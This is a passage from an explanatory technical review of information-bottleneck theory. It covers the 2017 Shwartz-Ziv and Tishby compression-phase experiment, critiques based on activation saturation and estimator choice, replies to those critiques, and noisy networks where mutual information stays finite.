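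A reviewer of Kleinman and colleagues' paper raised the related objection that the bottleneck defines the best representation for a given input and output but does not predict how several brain areas should divide the work. The reviewer also noted that colour can hardly be irrelevant to a decision based on it, and that researchers already knew that motor areas lose sensory information. The editors of eLife, which published the paper with its reviews, judged the evidence for an information bottleneck "not complete".

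Kleinman and colleagues reply that the loss could not be assumed in advance. Under a rival principle called InfoMax, each area should keep as much information about the input as possible, which would provide backup copies and make it easier to switch between tasks. The premotor recordings count against InfoMax, but an area that keeps less than the maximum may still keep more than the minimum.

To show that premotor cortex holds only the minimum, researchers would have to measure everything it represents about the input, not only colour and the arrangement of the targets. Wang and colleagues found that premotor activity also varied with the strength of the evidence for a reach, which a representation of the side alone would leave out. The strength of the evidence might still be relevant if the output Y also includes when the monkey moves, since the monkeys reacted faster to clearer boards.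 Whether premotor cortex is close to the optimum therefore depends on how the researcher defines Y.

None of the monkey experiments tracked these areas while the animals learned their tasks. Premotor cortex might have carried colour information early in training and lost it later, which would be compression, or it might never have carried it.

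## The 2017 experiment that reported a compression phase

Researchers can measure the same layer of an artificial network throughout training, so they can tell whether it lost information or never had it. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby did this in 2017 and reported that layers spend most of training losing information about the input. Their experiment followed up a theoretical proposal from 2015.

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proposed comparing every layer of a network with the information-bottleneck (IB) curve. The curve gives the most information about the label that any representation can carry for each amount of information about the input. They argued that good layers should lie near this curve, and that later layers should correspond to smaller values of β, the weight given to information about the label. They saw no reason to expect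 existing training methods to reach the best point for a limited training set, and hoped for new methods that would bring layers closer to it. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby made the stronger claim that ordinary stochastic gradient descent already brings layers to the curve.

### The three self-consistent equations

Tishby and colleagues had shown in 1999 that an optimal representation must satisfy three equations, the first of which is the formula for p(t|x) given earlier:

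p(t|x) = [p(t) / Z(x,β)] · exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)])

p(t) = Σₓ p(t|x) p(x)

p(y|t) = Σₓ p(y|x) p(x|t)

The first equation assigns representations to inputs, favouring representations whose typical labels resemble the input's own. The second calculates how often each representation occurs across all inputs. The third averages the label probabilities of the inputs that share a representation. *The Dual Information Bottleneck* (2020) points out that this average is the best possible prediction of the label from the representation. The equations are self-consistent in that each uses the results of the others.

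Suppose an input has label 1 with 90% probability. There are two equally common representations, one associated with label 1 in 90% of cases and the other in 10%. The first equation gives the input the matching representation about 85% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99.9% of the time at β = 5, so a higher β makes the assignment less random.

One can start from a guess and apply the three equations in turn until the probabilities stop changing. The result may not be optimal, because some solutions fall short of the IB curve (*The Information Bottleneck's Ordinary Differential Equation*, 2023). For example, a representation that is the same for every input satisfies all three equations at any β, but is optimal only when β is small.

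### An artificial task with 4,096 inputs

Each input in the 2017 experiment consisted of 12 binary numbers, one for each of 12 points spread evenly over a sphere. There were 2¹², or 4,096, possible patterns, all equally likely, so the input had an entropy of 12 bits.

The labelling rule started from a number, f(x), that stays the same when the sphere rotates, so patterns that are rotations of one another had the same label probabilities. This symmetry divides the 4,096 patterns into 64 classes. Identifying the class takes at most 6 bits, so a layer could lose at least half of the 12 bits about the input without losing any information about the label.

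The simplest rule would assign label 1 whenever f(x) exceeded a threshold, θ. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby made the label slightly random by using a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to turn the distance from the threshold into a probability:

p(y = 1|x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(f(x) − θ)))

They chose θ so that the two labels were about equally common and made γ large enough that the input carried about 0.99 bits of information about the label.

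The networks had up to seven fully connected hidden layers, with 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units. For the averaged training paths, the paper instead lists 12 inputs, hidden layers of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 units, and one output. Hidden units used tanh activations. The loss was cross-entropy, with no added penalty on large weights or on information about the input.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 networks, each with different random starting weights and a different random sample of patterns. They sorted each unit's output into 30 bins to estimate I(X;T) and I(T;Y) over all 4,096 patterns, so I(T;Y) also reflects how well a layer represents the labels of patterns outside the training sample.

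The task was synthetic, although some later papers describe it as MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby did train a network on MNIST, but only to examine its gradients, and they did not measure the information in its layers.

### Two phases in the information plane

Before training, the deeper layers carried little information about the label, because layers with random weights had lost much of it. During about the first 350 epochs (passes through the training sample), I(T;Y) rose quickly in every layer. I(X;T) then fell slowly until the layers settled, after as many as 10,000 epochs, so this second phase took up more than 95% of that time.

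On the information plane, a layer's path therefore goes up first and then bends to the left. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) describes I(X;T) as also rising during the first phase, which would make the path go up and to the right at first. The 50 networks followed very similar paths, so Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby averaged them. They also found the same two phases with a different rule that had no rotational symmetry.

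The paper makes three claims that require different evidence:

- Training has two phases, fitting and then compression.
- Compression explains why deep networks generalise well.
- Noise in the gradients causes compression.

The paths support the claim of two phases in these small networks, but only for binned information, which can fall merely because patterns of activity have moved closer together. The compression could also depend on the tanh function. Later experiments tested this by replacing tanh.

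There is some evidence of two phases in larger networks. *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?* (2020) found both fitting and compression in a ResNet, although fitting took 5 to 10 epochs, longer than the 2017 paper had suggested. Compression also occurred in a network trained, without category labels, to reproduce its input, so discarding detail that labels do not require cannot be the only reason for compression.

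*Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (2025) argues that fitting and compression happen together at every step rather than in separate phases, and that compression comes mainly from the network's architecture. It also says the wider evidence shows that compression is not universal.

### Why the labels contained noise

One of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's two reasons for making the labels slightly random was that, as mentioned earlier, mutual information cannot distinguish a simple rule from an arbitrary one when the labels are fixed. With the sigmoid, labels are less certain for patterns near the threshold than for those far from it, so the probabilities reflect the shape of the rule.

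The other reason concerns the IB curve. In the earlier example of eight images with two categories and four brightness levels, the curve rises in a straight line until both I(X;T) and I(T;Y) equal 1 bit. It then stays flat because more information about the image adds no information about the category. Kolchinsky and colleagues show that the curve always has this shape when each input has exactly one label.

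Researchers usually trace the curve by minimising the bottleneck objective, I(X;T) − βI(T;Y), at different values of β. Points with the same objective value lie on a line of slope 1/β, and the optimum is where the highest such line touches the curve. In the eight-image example, the line touches only the corner when β is above 1 and the whole sloping segment when β is 1, so no value of β selects a single point partway up the segment.

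Kolchinsky and colleagues solve this problem by squaring the information about the input. With β attached to I(T;Y), as it is here, their version minimises

I(X;T)² − βI(T;Y)

On the sloping segment, both amounts of information equal some number a, so the expression becomes a² − βa, which is lowest at a = β/2. Setting β to 0.5 now selects the point at 0.25 bits, and setting it to 1 selects the one at 0.5 bits.

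They tried both objectives on MNIST, using a network with added noise and a two-unit bottleneck layer. The ordinary objective produced only three kinds of solution: little or no compression, one tight cluster of activity for each of the ten digits, or a single cluster for all of them. The squared version also produced intermediate solutions, such as three or six clusters.

These intermediate solutions were not especially useful summaries. In one with three clusters, the digits 1 and 7 each had their own cluster and the other eight digits shared the third. Other runs with the same β grouped the digits differently. The sloping segment also contains the trivial mixtures described earlier, which give either the category or a blank. A representation can therefore lie on the IB curve without grouping similar things together.

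The sigmoid never gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so the curve has no straight segment and each β corresponds to a single point. But an I(X;Y) of 0.99 bits leaves only about as much randomness as flipping one label in a thousand at random. Kolchinsky and colleagues prove that the same problems remain in approximate form when labels are nearly deterministic.

Their result also limits how much label information the layers can lose through compression. If labels are as predictable as those in the 2017 experiment, a network that always chooses the more likely label can lose at most about a tenth of a bit of information about the label between its first and last layers, and only a network that had not fully learned the rule could lose more.

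### How close the layers came to the curve

To test whether the trained layers were optimal, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby took each layer's actual p(y|t) and used the first self-consistent equation to calculate the ideal p(t|x) for different values of β. They chose the β whose ideal p(t|x) was closest to the layer's own. The five layers they tested lay very close to the IB curve. The chosen β fell with depth, as Tishby and Zaslavsky had proposed, and matched the slope of the curve at each layer's position.

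In this experiment, lying close to the curve is weak evidence of compression. The input almost determines the label, so most of the curve is nearly flat, and even an exact copy of the input, with 12 bits about the pattern and 0.99 bits about the label, lies on it. The agreement between β and the slope is a more demanding test, but Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby chose each β to give the best match, and a representation can satisfy the equations without being optimal.

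### The argument that compression improves generalisation

Tishby and Zaslavsky's case for compression rests on an existing theorem about learning from a limited sample. For n training examples, the theorem limits the error in estimating I(T;Y) to an amount proportional to

K|Y| / √n

where |Y| is the number of categories and K is the number of different values the representation can take. They treat K as roughly 2 to the power I(X;T), so each bit of compression halves the limit. They conclude that compression is "necessary for generalization".

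Shwartz-Ziv, whose name appears in both spellings, includes a related result in the thesis. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between a network's average loss on m examples and its expected loss satisfies

gap² ≤ [2^I(X;T) + log(2/δ)] / 2m

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, compressing a representation from 10 bits to 6 lowers the limit on the gap from about 0.23 to about 0.06. When the first term dominates, compressing by M bits lowers the limit as much as multiplying the number of examples by 2^M.

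These results only set an upper limit on the error, so they do not show that compression is necessary. A network that keeps a lot of information about its input has a weaker guarantee but may still generalise well. The second result is also limited to representations chosen independently of the examples, whereas a network learns its representation from them. Shwartz-Ziv acknowledges that this can lead to considerable overfitting, but argues that stochastic gradient descent avoids it.

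The 2017 experiment shows that compression can also do harm. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained networks on 5%, 45% and 85% of the patterns (about 205, 1,843 and 3,482). The fitting phase looked similar with the smallest and largest samples, but during compression, information about the label fell substantially with 5% of the patterns and mostly rose with 85%. The networks trained on the small sample lost information they needed for patterns they had not seen, and stopping their training earlier would have been better.

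As the training sample grew, the deeper layers ended up with more information about the label, but the middle layers also kept more information about the input, so they compressed it less. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby suggest that larger samples make more details of the input relevant. Training on 85% of the patterns covered most of the possible inputs, which is rarely true of training on photographs. Later experiments tested the link between compression and generalisation more directly, with conflicting results.

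### Gradient noise as the proposed cause

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby compared the size of each layer's average gradient with the gradient's standard deviation across the random batches in stochastic gradient descent. Early in training, in what they call the drift phase, the average was much larger, and the weights moved steadily in directions that reduced the error. After about 350 epochs, when the error was small, the standard deviation was much larger. They call this phase diffusion because the weights then moved mostly at random.

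Shwartz-Ziv's thesis describes both kinds of movement with one equation, which treats training as continuous:

dW = −∇L(W) dτ + √(2C(W)/b) dB

The first term moves the weights, W, in the direction that reduces the training loss, L, over time, τ. The second adds noise from a random walk, B. The strength of the noise in each direction depends on C(W), and the constant b sets its overall strength. When the gradient of the loss becomes small, the random term dominates.

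According to Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, the weights then wander among the many settings that keep the training error low. Over time, their distribution approaches the highest-entropy distribution consistent with that error. They argue that this also maximises H(X|T), the remaining uncertainty about the input. Since H(X) stays at 12 bits, I(X;T) must then fall.

The step from random weights to uncertainty about the input is the weakest part of this argument. If a unit multiplies its input by a single weight, the output still identifies the input exactly, whatever non-zero value the weight randomly reaches. Random movement of the weights therefore causes compression only if it tends to produce weights that give different inputs the same output, at least at the resolution of the bins. The 2017 paper left the rigorous analysis for later work.

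Its main evidence was timing, since the gradients changed at about the same epoch as the paths in the information plane bent to the left. A later version of the paper, included in Shwartz-Ziv's thesis, repeated the comparison with different batch sizes and found a roughly linear relationship between when the gradients changed and when compression started, with later changes matching later starts. This is stronger evidence than a single coincidence, but batch size also affects how quickly a network fits its labels, and the end of fitting could trigger both changes without one causing the other.

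The change in the gradients also occurred on MNIST, and Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby took this as enough reason to expect compression there. But gradient measurements alone cannot show that a layer has lost information. *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) measured gradients in convolutional networks trained on small photographs. In networks with more than enough weights to fit the training images, the average gradient and the typical batch gradient both kept shrinking, while the signal-to-noise ratio levelled off, much as it had late in training in the 2017 experiment.

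Diffusion might also help generalisation without compression, that is, without a fall in I(X;T). A steady push of one unit per step moves a weight by 10,000 units in 10,000 steps, whereas pushes of one unit in random directions typically move it by about 100. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) uses this difference in rates to explain why networks learn real patterns faster than errors in the labels. A real pattern pushes the network's predictions consistently in one direction, while the random variation between batches largely cancels out.

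Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby also used diffusion to explain why deep networks train faster than shallow ones. They trained networks with one to six hidden layers on 80% of the patterns. The output of the network with one hidden layer still carried too little information about the label after 10,000 epochs, while the output of the network with six carried all the relevant information within 400 epochs.

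In simple diffusion, entropy grows with the logarithm of time, so the time needed for compression grows exponentially with the amount of compression. Adding layers divides the compression into smaller parts, because each layer starts from the compressed output of the one before. If one layer takes e⁶, or about 403, steps to compress by six units, three layers that compress by two units each take only 3e², or about 22, steps in total.

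The results fit this explanation only partly. The six-layer networks had learned the rule by about the time compression was beginning in the main experiment, so much of their advantage may have come from faster fitting. They also had more units and weights than the shallower networks. Shwartz-Ziv's thesis later reported that training time fell as a power of the number of layers, not exponentially, dropping by a factor of about 3.5 with each doubling. In the deeper networks, the first hidden layer, with 12 units, kept almost all its information about both the input and the label.

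Training on all the examples at every step removes the noise between batches, so it directly tests whether that noise is the cause, as proposed. *Learning in PINNs* (2024) summarises later studies that also found compression under this kind of training and attributed it to activity patterns forming clusters.

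## Compression under other activation functions

The networks in the 2017 experiment used tanh, which flattens at both ends. Saxe et al. (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, tested whether tanh caused the reported compression. They also examined the experiment's claims about the two phases, about generalisation and about gradient noise, and concluded that none of them holds in general. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) published an updated version with slightly more cautious wording.

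### A single unit with a growing weight

To isolate the effect of tanh, Saxe and colleagues analysed a network with one hidden unit. The input, X, is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The unit multiplies it by a weight, w, and applies tanh. T is the result after sorting into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1, as in the 2017 experiment. Since the input fully determines the bin, I(X;T) equals the entropy of T, which depends only on how probable each bin is. The probability of a bin with boundaries bᵢ and bᵢ₊₁ is the chance that the input falls in the range that the activation function, f, maps into that bin:

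pᵢ = P(f⁻¹(bᵢ)/w ≤ X < f⁻¹(bᵢ₊₁)/w)

The table gives the result for five weights. The last column is for a ReLU instead of tanh, with enough bins of the same width to cover the activity.

| Weight | Inputs in the two end bins (tanh) | Bits (tanh) | Bits (ReLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 9% | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 87% | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 99% | 1.2 | 6.8 |

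With a weight of 0.01, tanh activity stays so close to 0 that it fills only the two middle bins, and T gives only the sign of the input. With a weight of 1, activity spreads almost evenly over all 30 bins, so the entropy of T is close to its maximum of log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits. With a weight of 100, nearly all the activity falls in the two end bins, and T again gives little more than the sign.

The unit loses no information, because tanh gives every input a different output. The estimate falls because each end bin covers an unlimited range of inputs. With a weight of 10, the top bin contains every input above about 0.17. A unit is called saturated when its outputs cluster at the flat ends of the curve like this.

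A ReLU outputs 0 for negative inputs, which make up half of the total, whatever the weight. For positive inputs, doubling the weight spreads the activity over twice as many bins, which adds 1 bit for those inputs, or about half a bit on average across all inputs. A ReLU also has no upper limit at which activity can pile up.

The model explains compression during training only if the weights grow, and Saxe and colleagues argue that in tanh networks they nearly always must. Tanh is almost a straight line near 0, so a network with small weights can compute only a roughly linear function. In their copy of the 2017 network, activity in the last three layers did move into the end bins. Saturation is another possible explanation for slow progress late in training, because on the flat parts of the curve a change in a weight hardly changes the output, which makes the gradients small.

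A different choice of bins can remove the compression. When Saxe and colleagues spaced the bin boundaries evenly along the input to tanh instead of its output, the bins near −1 and 1 became much narrower, and the same tanh network showed no compression in most layers. When they used the full precision of the computer's numbers, most layers stayed at 12 bits throughout training, enough to identify every pattern. Only the smallest, deepest layers compressed, near the end.

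*Learning in PINNs* similarly interprets compression in its tanh networks as mainly saturation and not necessarily a large loss of information.

### ReLU networks

Saxe and colleagues first reproduced the 2017 result using the original code, then replaced tanh with ReLU in the hidden layers. Since ReLU activity has no upper limit, they waited until training ended and divided the range between the lowest and highest activity reached at any point in training into 100 equal bins. I(X;T) rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. Only the output layer compressed, and its two units used a sigmoid, which is flat at both ends.

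They also trained larger networks on MNIST, with hidden layers of 1,024, 20, 20 and 20 units. Here they used kernel density estimation, which treats each pattern of activity as a small cloud instead of a point. If hᵢ is the pattern for image i, P is the number of images and σ² is the variance of the added noise, then

I(X;T) ≤ −(1/P) Σᵢ log₂ [ (1/P) Σⱼ exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²) ]

This upper limit depends only on the distances between patterns. For two images, with their setting of σ² = 0.1, it is about 0.04 bits if the patterns are 0.1 apart and 0.99 bits if they are 1 apart. Again, the tanh network compressed, while the ReLU network did so only in its output layer. Each MNIST result came from a single training run because the calculation required a lot of computation.

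Results with two other activation functions fitted the explanation. On the 12-bit task, softsign, which flattens at both ends but more slowly than tanh, produced modest compression. Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, produced none. Compression also appeared with tanh but not with ReLU when measured by a third method, based on distances between neighbouring points.

Saturation does not always produce visible compression. Geiger describes a convolutional network with sigmoid units in which estimates of I(X;T) and I(T;Y) both rose rapidly and never fell. That study used yet another estimator, so its result isn't directly comparable.

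### Linear networks, where the calculation is exact

Networks might also compress without saturating, for example by discarding some directions of the input or by making their units respond similarly. A single unit with a single input can do neither, so Saxe and colleagues studied linear networks, which have no activation function, in a teacher–student setup. A fixed teacher network produces the target by computing a weighted sum of the inputs and adding noise. A student network with one or more hidden layers learns to predict the target from examples.

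If the inputs are normally distributed, I(X;T) can be calculated exactly for a whole layer once some noise is added to its activity. For one unit with weight w, an input of variance 1 and noise of variance σ², it is

I(X;T) = ½ log₂(1 + w²/σ²)

The student networks did not compress, whether they had one hidden layer or five. Saxe and colleagues calculated the information exactly, so a poor estimator cannot explain the result. But they added noise to the calculation that the networks did not contain, only to keep the information finite, so the amount of information still depends on the noise variance σ² they chose.

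The formula also shows why such values are hard to compare between networks. Suppose a hidden unit has an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 1. With noise of variance 1, it carries about 1.7 bits. If we divide the incoming weight by 3 and multiply the outgoing weight by 3, the unit carries only 0.5 bits, but the network gives the same output for every input and therefore generalises equally well.

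In these experiments, every input had the same variance and the teacher's weights were random, so no direction of the input stood out. Saxe and colleagues point out that in real data, the directions that vary most may also be the most relevant, a case they did not test.

### Generalisation with and without compression

Saxe and colleagues found networks with every combination of compression and generalisation.

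| Network | Compression in hidden layers | Performance on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Tanh, 12-bit task | Yes | Good |
| Tanh, 12-bit task, trained on 30% of the data | Yes | Modest overfitting |
| ReLU, 12-bit task | No | Good |
| Linear, teacher–student task | No | Good in one case, substantial overfitting in another |

The linear network that overfitted was trained on as many examples as it had inputs, which is the worst case according to earlier theory. Its hidden layer lost information about the target but not about the input.

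These examples refute the claim that good generalisation requires this kind of compression, but they are too few to show how often the two occur together. They also do not rule out that compression helps in some networks.

### Training without gradient noise

Saxe and colleagues tested whether gradient noise causes compression by training networks either on one randomly chosen example per weight update or on every training example at every update. Tanh networks compressed strongly under both methods, while ReLU networks did not compress strongly under either. Gradient noise is therefore not necessary for the compression seen in the tanh networks.

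The timing evidence from 2017 was also weaker than it had seemed. The average gradient went from large to small relative to its variation between examples in both the tanh and ReLU networks, but the ReLU networks did not compress. The same change appeared in a linear network with one hidden unit, which could not compress because its weight kept growing.

Saxe and colleagues explain that weights start small and nearly all need to grow, so at first the gradients from different examples point in a consistent direction. Near the minimum of the loss, the average gradient is close to zero, but the gradients from individual examples still point in different directions. The change in the gradients therefore shows that the network is close to fitting its data, whether or not it has lost information about the input.

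They also object to the inference that random weights imply uncertainty about the input. Even if the noise gives the weights their highest-entropy distribution, that distribution describes how weights differ between training runs, whereas H(X|T) describes how uncertain the input is given the activity of one trained network. Maximising the entropy of the weights therefore need not maximise H(X|T).

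### Information about the irrelevant part of the input

A network might still benefit from ignoring inputs that contain only noise. In their last experiment, Saxe and colleagues gave a linear student network 100 inputs, only 30 of which the teacher network used. They calculated how much information the student's hidden layer carried about those 30, about the other 70, and about all 100 together.

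Information about the whole input did not fall, and information about the 30 relevant inputs rose strongly. Information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first, then fell while the network was still learning to use the relevant ones, not in a separate phase afterwards.

A small example shows how the total can rise while one part falls. Suppose a linear unit adds a relevant input with weight a to an irrelevant input with weight b, both of variance 1, plus noise of variance 1. Its information about the whole input is ½ log₂(1 + a² + b²), and its information about the irrelevant part is

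½ log₂(1 + b²/(a² + 1))

When both weights are 1, the unit carries 0.79 bits in total and 0.29 bits about the irrelevant input. If training raises a to 3 and leaves b at 1, the total rises to 1.73 bits, but information about the irrelevant input falls to 0.07 bits. The irrelevant input still reaches the unit as strongly as before, but the stronger relevant signal masks it.

Masking is less of a problem in a layer with many units, because the activity of some units can help separate the signals mixed in others. Saxe and colleagues measured the whole layer, so the fall in information they found is stronger evidence of a loss than a fall in single units would be. But it still depends on the assumed noise, because without noise a layer could keep the irrelevant inputs at a very low amplitude without losing any information about them.

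This result is the closest link between the compression experiments and the pruning studies. Muratore and colleagues found that training reduced luminance information in VGG-16, but they measured it only in single units. The linear networks show that a layer can lose information about an irrelevant property without any fall in I(X;T), so the loss of luminance information could happen without a compression phase and does not show that one occurred.

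The comparison is limited because the irrelevant inputs in the linear task were separate from the relevant ones and had no use. In a photograph, luminance is part of the same pixels that show the object, and an early layer needs differences in luminance to find edges.

### Replies about ReLU networks

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby defended their results in the public review discussion of Saxe and colleagues' 2018 paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations. According to Noshad, Zeng and Hero (2018) in *Scalable Mutual Information Estimation using Dependence Graphs*, they argued that Saxe and colleagues had missed compression in ReLU networks because they estimated mutual information poorly.

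In the 2019 version, Saxe and colleagues answer that a better estimator would not settle the matter. In a network without noise, the true value of the information is generally infinite, so a researcher must first choose bins or add noise, and that choice can determine whether the information falls. The exact calculation for linear networks supports this answer, but it doesn't show that the choices for ReLU networks were good. The 2019 version also narrows the 2018 claim that functions like ReLU "do not compress in general" to the claim that they "do not always compress".

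In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) criticise using the same range of bins for every layer throughout training. They found that the highest activity could differ a hundredfold between layers and epochs. If the overall maximum is 100 and there are 100 bins, a layer whose activity stays below 1 falls entirely into the lowest bin and appears to carry 0 bits, so the estimate can only rise after that.

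They instead set new boundaries for each layer at each epoch, so that every bin contained the same number of distinct activity values. If all the activity in a layer doubles, the boundaries double too and the estimate doesn't change, so growing weights alone no longer raise it as they do with fixed bins. They also adapted the kernel density method by adding more noise to layers with higher activity.

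With these methods, the hidden layers of ReLU networks on the 12-bit task either compressed first and then gained information, only gained information, or hardly changed, depending on the network's random starting weights. The rises and falls mostly cancelled out when averaged over 50 networks. Tanh still produced the strongest compression, but three functions that, unlike tanh, are not flat at both ends (ELU, Swish and centred softplus) also compressed on average.

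Centred softplus is softplus shifted down to pass through zero. The shift removes no information, so the difference in compression between the two must come from how the networks train. Saturation is therefore not the only cause of apparent compression.

Chelombiev and colleagues also found that L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, made ReLU networks compress strongly late in training. Shwartz-Ziv cites a similar result on MNIST, where ReLU networks compressed with a penalty on large weights but not without it. These results give only limited support to the 2017 theory, which held that stochastic gradient descent causes compression without any such penalty.

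Geiger finds the adaptive results hard to interpret because the bins change along with the activity. Clustering alone can lower the estimate with adaptive bins, as it can with fixed ones. Chelombiev and colleagues acknowledge that they did not derive their methods rigorously and tested only very small networks.

Noshad and colleagues gave a more direct reply by studying an MNIST network with the same layer sizes as the one Saxe and colleagues used. Their estimator rounds each input and each pattern of activity to a grid and assigns the results to a limited number of groups. It then counts how often each input group occurs with each activity group. It combines estimates from several grid sizes to reduce the error from any one grid. Averaged over 20 training runs, all the hidden layers compressed to some degree with both ReLU and tanh. They also found compression in a second fully connected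 ReLU network and in a convolutional one.

Noshad and colleagues point out that the upper limit from the kernel density method was sometimes twice the lower limit, so the earlier estimates were imprecise. But they also trained with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, while Saxe and colleagues used ordinary stochastic gradient descent and a single run.

Noshad and colleagues describe their estimates as highly accurate, but their proof of accuracy assumes that a certain ratio of probabilities has an upper limit, which is not true when activity is an exact function of a continuous input. Nearby activity patterns usually fall into the same group, so Geiger suggests that the layers may have compressed only in the sense that these patterns moved closer together.

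In *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks*, Gabrié, Manoel and colleagues (2018) designed large networks whose information they could calculate with a formula from statistical physics. Any weight matrix can be written as a rotation, a stretch and another rotation. They fixed the rotations at random and trained only the stretches, which kept the weights close to the random form the formula requires. They assumed a little noise in the calculation, although the networks themselves had none. They had proved the formula only for certain two-layer networks with random weights, but it gave the correct values throughout training in linear networks, where they could check it.

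Geiger reports that in their networks combining linear and ReLU layers, information about the input fell during training, sometimes after a short rise. Results were less consistent in networks whose only activation function was a straight line clipped flat at both ends, and they depended on the size of the initial weights. Compression can therefore occur with ReLU in networks much larger than the 2017 networks, although the restriction on the weights makes these networks unusual.

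Together, these replies show that the lack of compression in the first ReLU experiments is not a general rule, but not that Saxe and colleagues miscalculated. Geiger argues that results from different estimators only appear to conflict, because fixed bins, adaptive bins and added noise measure different things. The replies also don't undermine the explanation of the original tanh result, since a saturated tanh unit will appear to compress when the bins are fixed and equally wide.

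### Replies about generalisation and gradient noise

Two of the replies support Saxe and colleagues on generalisation. Chelombiev and colleagues found that a network's accuracy was correlated with compression in its output layer, but not significantly with compression in its hidden layers. Geiger's explanation for the output layer is that, as a network becomes more confident, its output probabilities move towards 0 or 1 and fill fewer bins. Gabrié and colleagues also found no clear link between compression in their networks and better performance on new data.

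The L2 experiment cannot show that compression prevented overfitting. The regularised networks compressed and kept improving on test data, but the penalty on large weights might have caused both effects.

None of the three replies challenges the finding that tanh networks compress without gradient noise. Chelombiev and colleagues and Noshad and colleagues trained with Adam, and Gabrié and colleagues with stochastic gradient descent, so none of them tested whether removing the noise stops compression. Geiger mentions one study in which stochastic gradient descent compressed the output layer more than Adam did, so the training method may still affect the amount of compression.

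## Noisy networks, where the information is finite

Saxe and colleagues and their critics argued about how to estimate I(X;T). In most ordinary networks, though, the true value is either infinite or constant, so even a perfect estimator could not have shown it falling during training. Researchers had to change the networks to get a finite value that depends on the weights.

### Why the true value does not change

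A number drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1 has infinitely many binary digits, each carrying 1 bit of information. A noiseless unit therefore carries infinitely many bits if the number can be recovered exactly from its output. Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, prove a general version of this for whole layers. They show that I(X;T) is infinite for almost every choice of weights, even in a layer with a single unit, if the input varies continuously, at least in part, and the activation function is of a suitable kind. The function must either rise smoothly everywhere, as tanh does, or stretch and squeeze distances only within fixed limits, as does a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero.

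The theorem doesn't cover the ordinary ReLU because this function can map a whole range of inputs to zero. I(X;T) can then be finite, but Amjad and Geiger show that it may change only in jumps as the weights change.

Treating the inputs as a finite set, as in the 2017 experiment, makes the information finite, but also constant throughout training. In a tanh layer, two different inputs produce exactly the same activity only if the weights take very special values. The layer therefore distinguishes all n inputs, and if they are equally likely, I(X;T) equals log₂ n, which is 12 bits for the 4,096 patterns of 2017. I(T;Y) is constant too, because a layer that distinguishes every input keeps all the input's information about the label.

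Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* by measuring the 2017 network with bins of different widths. With bins 0.0001 wide, every hidden layer stayed close to 12 bits at almost every epoch. Wider bins gave curves with very different shapes, so the falls in those curves reflect how training moves the points relative to the bins, not changes in I(X;T).

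### Putting the noise inside the network

Goldfeld and colleagues made the information finite by adding random noise to the output of every hidden unit. Saxe and colleagues had also added noise, but only when they calculated the information. In Goldfeld's networks, the noise was present during and after training, so each layer received the noisy output of the one before. I(X;T) therefore describes a limit on the network itself, and its true value obeys the data processing inequality.

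A little noise hardly affected performance. In a convolutional network trained on MNIST, the average number of errors on 10,000 test digits was 50 without noise, 51 with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and 86 with 0.2. It jumped to about 2,200 with 0.5. At low noise levels, the layers' representations of the digits were also similar to those in the noiseless network.

To estimate the information, the researchers split it into two terms:

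I(X;T) = h(T) − average of h(T|X=x) over all inputs x

Here h is differential entropy, the version of entropy for continuous variables. The first term measures how spread out the layer's activity is overall, and the second how spread out it is when the same input is repeated. Because the researchers had chosen the noise themselves, they knew that each noiseless value became the centre of a Gaussian cloud. They needed to sample only the centres, which they did by running the network many times. For a tanh layer with d units and noise of standard deviation β, they proved that the average error with n samples is at most

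[8cᵈ + d log(1 + 1/β²)] / (4√n)

where c is a known constant. Four times as many samples halve this limit, but it grows exponentially with the number of units. Any good estimator for this problem has the same difficulty, so the method suits only small layers.

Even for the small 2017 network, the formula required 4 billion samples to guarantee an error below roughly 1.2 bits. Goldfeld and colleagues used 4 million, so the guarantee does not apply to their published curves, but they had checked that adding more samples did not change the results.

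### How four distinguishable inputs become two

Suppose a unit receives one of four equally likely inputs, two from each of two categories, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its output. The table gives its noiseless output for each input and the information that its noisy output carries about which input it received.

| Outputs for category A | Outputs for category B | Gap within a category, in noise standard deviations | I(X;T) in bits |
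|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5, −0.5 | 0.5, 1.5 | 10 | 2.00 |
| −1.01, −0.99 | 0.99, 1.01 | 0.2 | 1.01 |
| −10.1, −9.9 | 9.9, 10.1 | 2 | 1.49 |
| −50.5, −49.5 | 49.5, 50.5 | 10 | 2.00 |

In the first row, the noise almost never makes one input look like another, so the unit carries the full 2 bits. In the second, the two inputs of each category have moved so close together that the noise hides the difference between them. The unit still carries the 1 bit that identifies the category, but it has lost nearly all of the other bit.

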